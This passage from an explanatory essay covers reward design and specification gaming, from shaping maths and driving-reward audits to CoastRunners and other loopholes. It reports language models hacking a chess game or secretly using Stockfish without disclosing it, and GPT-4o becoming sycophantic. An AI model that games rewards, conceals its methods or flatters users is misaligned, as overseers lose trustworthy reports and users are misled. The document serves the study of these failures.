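With a discount factor of 0.95, delivery earns 11.9 and pacing back and forth earns 10.3, so the robot delivers. A designer who tests the reward at 0.95 will see nothing wrong with it. If the designer later raises the factor to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead, the best policy becomes pacing.

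In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (recounted in Klassen's 2016 lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Charging the robot 1 for each step back would cut the return from pacing to 0.5. In a larger world, though, the designer would have to find and price every possible loop. Ng, Harada and Russell published a general repair in 1999, which Klassen's lecture explains. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

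γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

that is, the discount factor times the next state's potential, minus the current state's potential.

For the robot, the potential can be minus the distance to the table, so it starts at −3 and rises to −2, −1 and then 0. The first step forward now earns a reward of 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. The returns with a discount factor of 0.99 are as follows.

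| Behaviour | Reward only at the table | Bonus of 1 per forward step | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the table | 9.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 | 3 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The potential-based bonus raises every return by exactly 3. Written out over a whole run, the extra rewards are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

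where Φ₀ is the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ that of the next state, and so on. Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except −Φ₀, which is 3 here. All the behaviours start from the same tile, so they all gain the same amount and their order stays as it was. When a run ends, the discounted potential of its final state is left over, and the designer should therefore set the potential of every end state to 0.

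*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this kind of shaping to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A hiker who walks in a loop gains no height overall, whatever the route.

Potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies but does not guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the benefit depends on the task's own rewards and on the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the highest return the agent could get from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train the agent. Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. For example, if that reward has no term for the vase in the robot's path, the shaped reward will not discourage the robot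 from breaking it either.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write reward functions. The participants, from four American research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to submit their best combination. They thought aloud as they worked and were paid $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

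The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A run lasts 200 steps, and the goal is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry.

Participants had to set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A perfect answer is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, so nobody needed shaping, but 97 per cent of the participants shaped their rewards.

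Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the task as the best policy for the true goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the layout would vary, so the 16 rewards (53 per cent) that failed in the second layout did not correctly express the task.

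The main cause was that people scored single moments, while the algorithm maximises a sum of rewards. About 83 per cent of the participants ranked the four states from best to worst, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. The ranking seems reasonable, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Even on a good trip, an agent that goes to eat walks nine steps at 0.3 each, eats for about ten steps at 1 each, becomes thirsty and walks nine steps back at −1 each. It earns about 3.7 in 28 steps, while an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

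Participants also overfit their rewards. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative with one algorithm and group of settings but loses to it across a wider range. They suspected that designing a reward by trial and error fits it to the algorithm as well as to the task. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way, by training an agent, looking at the result, adjusting the reward and trying again.

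One experiment tested how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the discount factor. For each discount factor, it trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task, then ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its agents spent an average of about 94,000 of 400,000 steps not hungry at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

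Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues tested 107 of the participants' own rewards with four common algorithms, and only one of the six pairs of algorithms gave rankings with a correlation above 0.2. The rankings are based on scores that cover all of training, so a low score may mean that the agent learned slowly, not that the reward expressed the wrong goal. But a designer who judges rewards by watching agents train would find it hard to tell the two apart.

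In the study, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had tried but not submitted a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at an average of four more steps without hunger per 200-step run, but some differences were much larger. One participant tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms but submitted one that scored about 1,000.

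The study covers a single toy problem, and most of the participants were students working under time pressure. A professional team would have more time but a harder job, because its true objective would seldom be a count of steps.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

The calculation about the agent at the water can be done without training, using only the returns of two behaviours. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks, some of which use similar arithmetic, and applies them to published research on self-driving cars. It reviews 19 publications and examines 10 in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them.

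| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, not an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19, and 2 more arguable cases |
| Order of preference | A higher return for behaviour that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | More crashes allowed than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one milder one |
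| Missing outcomes | No term for something that matters, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms for the same outcome, such as a crash penalty and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjustment of the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | Reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions missing from the paper | 9 of 10 |

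The denominators differ because one of the ten detailed cases did not allow for crashes and only eight research teams described how they designed their reward. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

Many of the shaping terms sound like ordinary good driving, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking or keeping the steering wheel straight, and penalties for changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A similar term caused the milder loophole, in which a car in a racing game took poor lines through the bends because its reward favoured the centre of the track.

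To check the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. One of the rewards came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car moves completely into the wrong lane, and 0.00002 times the damage from a collision, which on Knox and colleagues' reading runs from 0 to 1. For a route of 1 km and a crash at 60 km/h, the return is

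500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car gets a reward of 0. The penalty for a total wreck equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, and the penalty for drifting into the wrong lane is 100,000 times larger.

This reward still gives the car some reason not to crash, because a crash ends the drive and a completed trip earns 1,003. But if the car can only stay parked or take a drive that is certain to end in a crash, it earns more by taking the drive.

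The check on risk is stricter, because it measures how many successful trips make up for one crash. Another of the rewards, for crossing a junction, passed the comparison with the parked car. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and returns 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1, and crashing halfway across returns −10.1. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, trying to cross is exactly as good as waiting when

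0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Any car that does better than that should, by this reward, set off. An owner who would accept no more than one crash per 100,000 successful crossings would need a crash penalty of about 180,000, not 10.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still have scored higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for the racing game, where the standards of the road do not apply, but the other eight were for ordinary driving.

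Researchers set crash penalties low because an agent crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty lowered for this reason is a form of shaping and should be temporary. The designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or start from a policy that already drives fairly well. If the penalty stays low, the final agent is trained to a safety standard that people would not accept on a road.

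Even a term that measures a real outcome can be hard to write. A designer might reward a taxi service for progress towards the destination, measured as the fraction of the route completed. A service that always drops its passengers halfway would then score 0.5 on average, the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

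The audit covers research papers rather than cars on sale, and classifying a term as shaping takes some judgement. The comparisons of returns also rest on assumed routes and speeds, but the margins are so wide that different assumptions probably wouldn't change the conclusions about most of these rewards.

### A score for agreement with a person

Comparing two behaviours can reveal a fault but gives little idea of how well the reward matches someone's wishes overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is the record of one run.) A person ranks a set of runs, or of policies whose outcomes involve chance, from best to worst. The reward ranks the same set by average return. The coefficient compares the two orders pair by pair:

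(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two orders agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. This statistic is Kendall's tau-b, which Booth and colleagues also used to compare their rankings of rewards.

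In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a reward gives a safe trip 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks this risky car above the parked one, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

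Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if all the runs have the same starting conditions, because it then shifts all their returns equally. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change it either. A designer can therefore use the coefficient to compare rewards that look quite different.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards, using Hungry Thirsty again. Eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 runs, supposedly from an expert on the task, and repeatedly chose which of two rewards fitted it better. Many of the rewards came from the participants in Booth and colleagues' study. A choice counted as right if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task than agents trained on the other. The practitioners were right 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards and the ranked runs, 93 per cent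 when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. They also found the work easier with the coefficient, rating its demands at 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.19 without it.

The test conditions favoured the coefficient. The expert's ranking actually came from the task's own score, so it had none of the errors and inconsistencies of a human ranking. The practitioners chose between two finished rewards, which is easier than writing one. They were also faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

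A single number also doesn't show which pairs are in the wrong order. Suppose another reward gives a parked car 20, a safe trip 10 and a crash −50. It also scores 0.67, because its only difference from people's ranking is that it puts staying parked above arriving safely. But this reward favours a car that never leaves home, while the earlier one favours a car that crashes on every tenth trip. This may be why most of the participants preferred to have the chart as well.

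### Faults that pass the tests

All these comparisons depend on someone thinking of the right behaviours to compare. Suppose the mug-carrying robot gets the faulty bonus of 1 for each step towards the table, and its owner ranks three runs from best to worst: walking straight to the table, stopping for good after two steps, and standing still. At a discount factor of 0.99, they return 12.8, 1.99 and 0. The returns put every pair in the owner's order, so the coefficient is 1. If someone adds a run in which the robot paces back and forth forever, which the owner likes least because it also drains the battery, its return of 50.3 is the highest. Three of the six pairs are now in the wrong order, and the coefficient drops to 0.

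Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using a varied set of runs, and took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200, but that world has only a few squares. In a larger world, the behaviour that matters may appear only after long training and stronger optimisation. By then, the designer may have approved the reward based on much less extreme behaviour.

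The result of the comparison also depends on the environment used. Eleven of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones, so all eleven would have passed a check that used only the easy layout. Similarly, for the driving rewards, a crash penalty that is adequate on an empty road may be far too small near a school.

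These tests also rely on the person's ranking being correct. If nobody mentions the vase, or the person ranking the runs does not see it break, a reward that ignores vases can get a perfect score. Knox and colleagues list passengers, the manufacturer, pedestrians, cyclists and local residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that there is no established way to measure how well a reward serves them all. A passenger in a hurry and a cyclist on the same road might rank the same drives differently, and a reward that scores 1 against the passenger's ranking would then score lower against the cyclist's. These limits apply whether a person or a language model wrote the reward.

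## How the solutions differ from what people would do

Testing a hand-written reward works only if someone thinks of the right behaviour to test. This is hard because the policy with the highest return is often one that no person would try, even in a game where people play for the same score.

### The boat race

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

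The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), it still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

The course has a limited number of targets, and a boat that finishes stops collecting them. The three targets in the lagoon keep reappearing, so a boat that circles there long enough will outscore one that finishes the race. The robot that paced back and forth to collect a bonus for each forward step had found the same kind of loop. Human players had the same scoring rule and could also have circled in the lagoon. OpenAI suggested training the agent on human demonstrations because the vast majority of people would try to finish the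 course.

### Other shortcuts

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a collection of about 60 such cases that they and others in the field had gathered. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. The reward described the intended result incompletely. A fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

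In another case, Christiano and colleagues used people's judgments of video clips as the reward for training a simulated hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. The error came from the human evaluation, not from code that described the task wrongly. The evaluator was judging a flat picture, so the hand only had to look right from one angle.

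A simulated robot that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked because of a bug in the simulator. With correct physics, a reward for distance covered might have been adequate. Rewriting the reward would probably have fixed the Lego task, but the hand task needed a second camera angle and the walking task needed a better simulator.

A collection like this shows how varied the causes are, but we can't use it to estimate how often training ends this way, because people add cases for being striking.

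### Strange moves that were right

Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on the same spectrum as one of the most admired moves in the history of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, as the 37th move of their second game. The move took Lee and the commentators completely by surprise and proved pivotal in the game, which AlphaGo won.

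Krakovna and colleagues write that there is no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones. That seems too strong for Go, where the reward depends only on winning, so any unexpected way to earn it is also an unexpected way to win. The difficulty does arise in tasks where people have never decided what they want.

Some surprising moves contain ideas that people can learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, worked with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing itself, without using human games. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another program that lacked it, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did. They then chose chess positions to illustrate each pattern.

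Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, and finally tried new ones that illustrated the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Positions in each test | AlphaZero's move found before | AlphaZero's move found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
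| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, so the later positions may have been easier, and the fourth player's gain was only one position. Still, all four improved, and their comments suggest that they understood the plans. In one position AlphaZero prepared to gain space by advancing a pawn that was sheltering its own king. The grandmaster who studied the plan understood its purpose but called the pawn's advance "not natural".

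Schut and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why AlphaZero plays this way. Chess players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which steer them towards some moves before they calculate, but AlphaZero learned no such rules from people. It also assumes that its opponent will play perfectly, whereas a person in a drawn position may complicate the game in the hope of a mistake. And its training included no penalty for winning slowly, so it sometimes chooses a long, gradual win where a person would simplify the position to finish sooner. Similarly, the mug-carrying robot with a discount factor of 1 earned the same return from a short route as from a long one.

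An odd policy deserves a closer look, but its oddness does not show that the reward is wrong, because the same kind of search that put a boat in a lagoon can also find excellent chess moves.

### What players already know

People playing CoastRunners saw boats, a track and opponents, and they knew what a race was. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on such knowledge. They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and takes it to a door. The only reward comes at the door. They made versions of the game with the same layout and rules but different graphics, and gave each version to 120 new people without explaining the goal.

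| What the graphics concealed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is (plain coloured blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What each object is (misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Where the objects are (decoy blocks everywhere) | 7.7 | 20.2 |
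| All of these cues | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People had been using the pictures to work out what the game would reward. With every cue hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

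The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so the researchers tested a reinforcement learning agent on a simpler one. People finished that game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid did not significantly affect the agent. It slowed down, to nearly half its speed, only when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's type of neural network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking patches of the screen alike.

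Prior knowledge can also make people miss rewards. Another of the games showed a robot and a princess, with extra rewards in places that looked empty. All 30 participants assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The people played badly if the designer put the extra rewards there on purpose. If the rewards were a coding mistake, the people played as the designer wanted, and the random agent found a bug that human testers would not have discovered, however many of them played. Many loopholes may be like this, because people take a few thousand actions in the parts of a game that make sense to them, while an agent takes millions wherever it can reach.

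The experiments by Dubey and colleagues explain why people overlook a loophole, but not why someone who has noticed one might leave it alone.

### Terms nobody writes down

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the wording includes neither exception. Almost every contract has such gaps because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some conditions. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in reward functions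 for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they don't treat the written terms as the whole agreement. Suppose a firm pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Like the mug-carrying robot, she could save a few seconds by walking through the vase, but she weighs the time saved against these consequences, which come from law and custom and are missing from the robot's reward function.

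The missing norms vary too much with the circumstances for a designer to add them to the reward. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody minds about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients, who may then mind very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robust solution will need AI systems that can consult norms outside their own reward, as the worker does.

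Their argument is an analogy with no experiment to support it, and they point out a weakness in it. The threat of dismissal affects the worker because she has interests of her own, while an agent trained on a reward has nothing to lose except that reward. Language models have since learned many human norms from text, but a model can still learn to break those norms if training rewards it for doing so.

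### Rewards as messages

People also treat rewards as information about what somebody wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) examined this from the teacher's side in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In their example, an owner wants a dog, Fido, to follow a path to the house, and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Fido learns the route if he takes the biscuits as a sign that he is going the right way. But if he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he learns to walk up and down the path and never goes in.

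Ho and colleagues describe the first kind of learner with Bayes' rule. The learner considers the various behaviours that the teacher might have in mind and asks how well each one explains the feedback so far:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

Suppose the mug-carrying robot with a bonus for each forward step starts by assigning equal probability to two possible targets, walking to the table and pacing back and forth. It also assumes that the owner rewards a correct step 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. It steps forward and gets a reward, which is equally likely under both targets. It then steps back and gets nothing. That has a probability of 0.9 if the owner wants it at the table and 0.1 if the owner wants it to pace, so the table is now nine times as likely as pacing. After a second round of the same feedback, the table is 81 times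 as likely, whereas a robot that maximised the same bonuses would pace forever.

One way to test what people mean by a reward is therefore to see whether they create such loops when they teach. In the first of three sets of experiments, participants gave feedback on single actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they trained one dog whose behaviour the researchers had programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximised the feedback while others interpreted it as a signal. In all three, people strongly tended to give rewards that made sense as signals, even though a reward-maximiser could exploit them.

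All these participants were teachers. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports four experiments on how people interpret the punishments they receive. People readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Points in a game are not punishments, so players may not read a score in the same way. If they do, that would help explain the boat race, because a player who takes the targets as markers of the route will follow them to the finish.

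### Partners with conventions

When people work together, they also rely on conventions about who does what. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a reward shared by several agents does not determine which of several equally good joint plans each of them will follow. Two cooks who meet in a narrow kitchen can pass equally well if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if they choose differently. If each chose at random, they would collide half the time. People avoid this through habits, which are not part of the reward function.

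An agent that trains only with copies of itself develops its own habits. Programs that learned the card game Hanabi together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this matters less in competitive games. In one of their small examples, a program that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the program plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but a mistake by the partner leaves it with 1, the worst possible result.

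They tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. They recorded pairs of people playing in five different kitchens and trained models to imitate them. They then trained some agents only with AI partners and others with one of these human models, and paired both kinds with a separate human model that neither had trained with.

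The agents trained only with AI partners did very well when paired with themselves and far worse when paired with the human model, where they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with a human model did much better. The pattern was weaker with real people. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in most kitchens, but the advantage was statistically significant in only some.

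The reward in these experiments was correct, since both cooks wanted to serve as much soup as possible. The agents lacked experience with human partners, and later work has improved cooperation without changing the reward. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to cope with a range of conventions and tested it with 25 people in one kitchen. Of the four agents tested, only this one beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

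In other cooking tasks, the reward itself leaves out something a human partner cares about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, even though it takes many extra moves. If the agent has learned that onion soup earns the most reward, it ruins the tomato soup. A considerate human partner would notice that the other cook was making tomato soup and fetch a tomato.

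### When people game their incentives

People do not always respect the spirit of a reward either. In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. Universities, for example, hoped that their staff would teach well but rewarded them mainly for research, so the staff concentrated on research.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite similar cases from economics. Some mechanics who are paid per repair mislead customers into buying repairs they don't need. When teachers' pay depends on test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Economists sometimes advise weakening or removing the incentive, for example by paying teachers a fixed salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for machines. They suggest that a self-driving car may need a smaller reward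 for speed than the designer could give it, because consideration for other drivers is so hard to reward.

Unwritten terms seem to protect a vase better than they protect a motorist from unnecessary repairs, because anyone can see that a vase is broken, but few customers can tell whether their car needed the repair.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the arrangements that Kerr criticised. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that it can be sensible to reward one and merely hope for the other. This can only work if people keep putting some effort into the unrewarded goal, which an agent that learns from the reward alone has no reason to do.

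In an experiment from April 2026, a score influenced people's choices but did not fully determine them. Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, asked 353 people to design chairs on a screen by adjusting features such as the legs, colours and materials. Each person had to make chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique. They worked first without a score, then with a score from 0 to 100 that changed after every adjustment. For about half of them, the score measured how closely a chair resembled those that earlier participants had designed for the same goal. For the rest, it favoured arbitrary features. The researchers told all participants that they could use the score as they liked.

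When a score was on the screen, people made more and faster adjustments and stayed longer with one feature before trying another. Their chairs were also slightly less varied. The average score rose by 19 points for people who saw the relevant score and by 10 for those who saw the arbitrary one. But the second group's chairs also improved when measured by the relevant score. These participants had kept working towards the goal, and the researchers conclude that the arbitrary score did not mislead them. In their comments, some participants said they had tried to maximise the score, while others said they had ignored it.

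This is weaker evidence against human gaming than it may seem. Participants earned $17 an hour whatever their score, so they had little reason to chase it, unlike a mechanic paid per repair. The scored round always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement. For the goal of a unique chair, even the relevant score was a poor proxy, since it favoured chairs like everyone else's. People with this goal rated it no more useful than the arbitrary score. Yet their final scores did not differ significantly from those for the other goals, which suggests that some of them may have followed a measure they did not trust.

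In some respects, therefore, people and trained agents differ only in degree. Both respond to what a measure rewards, but a person usually has other aims, faces penalties that the measure leaves out, and explores far fewer alternatives. Where these restraints are weak, as in the repair shop, people's behaviour looks much more like reward hacking.

### Cheating or resourcefulness

Even a clear description of what a system did may not settle whether it cheated. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* started a long argument about this. The researchers told language models to win against a chess engine that plays far better than they do. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, often hacked the game on their own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Altering the file that stores the position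 would be cheating in a tournament, but a programmer might legitimately do it to see how an engine handles a lost position.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, ran a more recent version of the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and only a win scored. The model used the chess engine Stockfish for help in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one. It never disclosed its use of Stockfish in its final answer.

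Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition of it as the capacity to do the task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. The model read it at the start of each of five runs, never used the engine, and lost every time. Hoang also looked for the smallest change that would stop the model from using the engine, trying 41 wordings three times each and then testing the best five in ten new runs. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was enough to reduce engine use to 1 run in 10.

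OpenAI trained this model to use tools, so it might reasonably count them as part of its ability. If it had understood that the engine was off limits and used it anyway, a definition that prohibited nothing should have made little difference. The results therefore support Hoang's view that the original test did not show a model knowingly breaking a rule. But Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. Most people would understand this without a definition, just as the worker understands that she should not break the vase. The model did not mention the engine, which could mean either that it was concealing its use or that it saw nothing to report.

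Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objects that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, whereas someone who gives an AI system a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend, and cannot list everything they would rather it didn't do. One of Hoang's other results supports this objection. A definition that read only "Your own knowledge" seems to exclude an engine as clearly as "Your own reasoning" does, but the model used the engine in 3 of 10 runs with the first and in none of 10 with the second. With so few runs, the gap could be due to chance, but it would have been hard to predict from the wording alone.

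## Rewards for language models: human ratings, automatic checks and faulty tasks

A carefully worded prompt can stop a language model from taking a shortcut on one occasion, but the rewards used in training shape what it does without such a prompt. Those rewards can be wrong when people give high ratings to answers that serve them badly, or when automatic checks pass bad results. The training tasks can also contain mistakes that make cheating the easiest way to pass.

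### Ratings and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

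OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

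Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the user ratings carry 20 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. Now suppose a second change moves another 20 per cent of the weight from the main signal to one with the same bias as the user ratings. The frank answer then scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery, although either change alone would have left the frank answer ahead.

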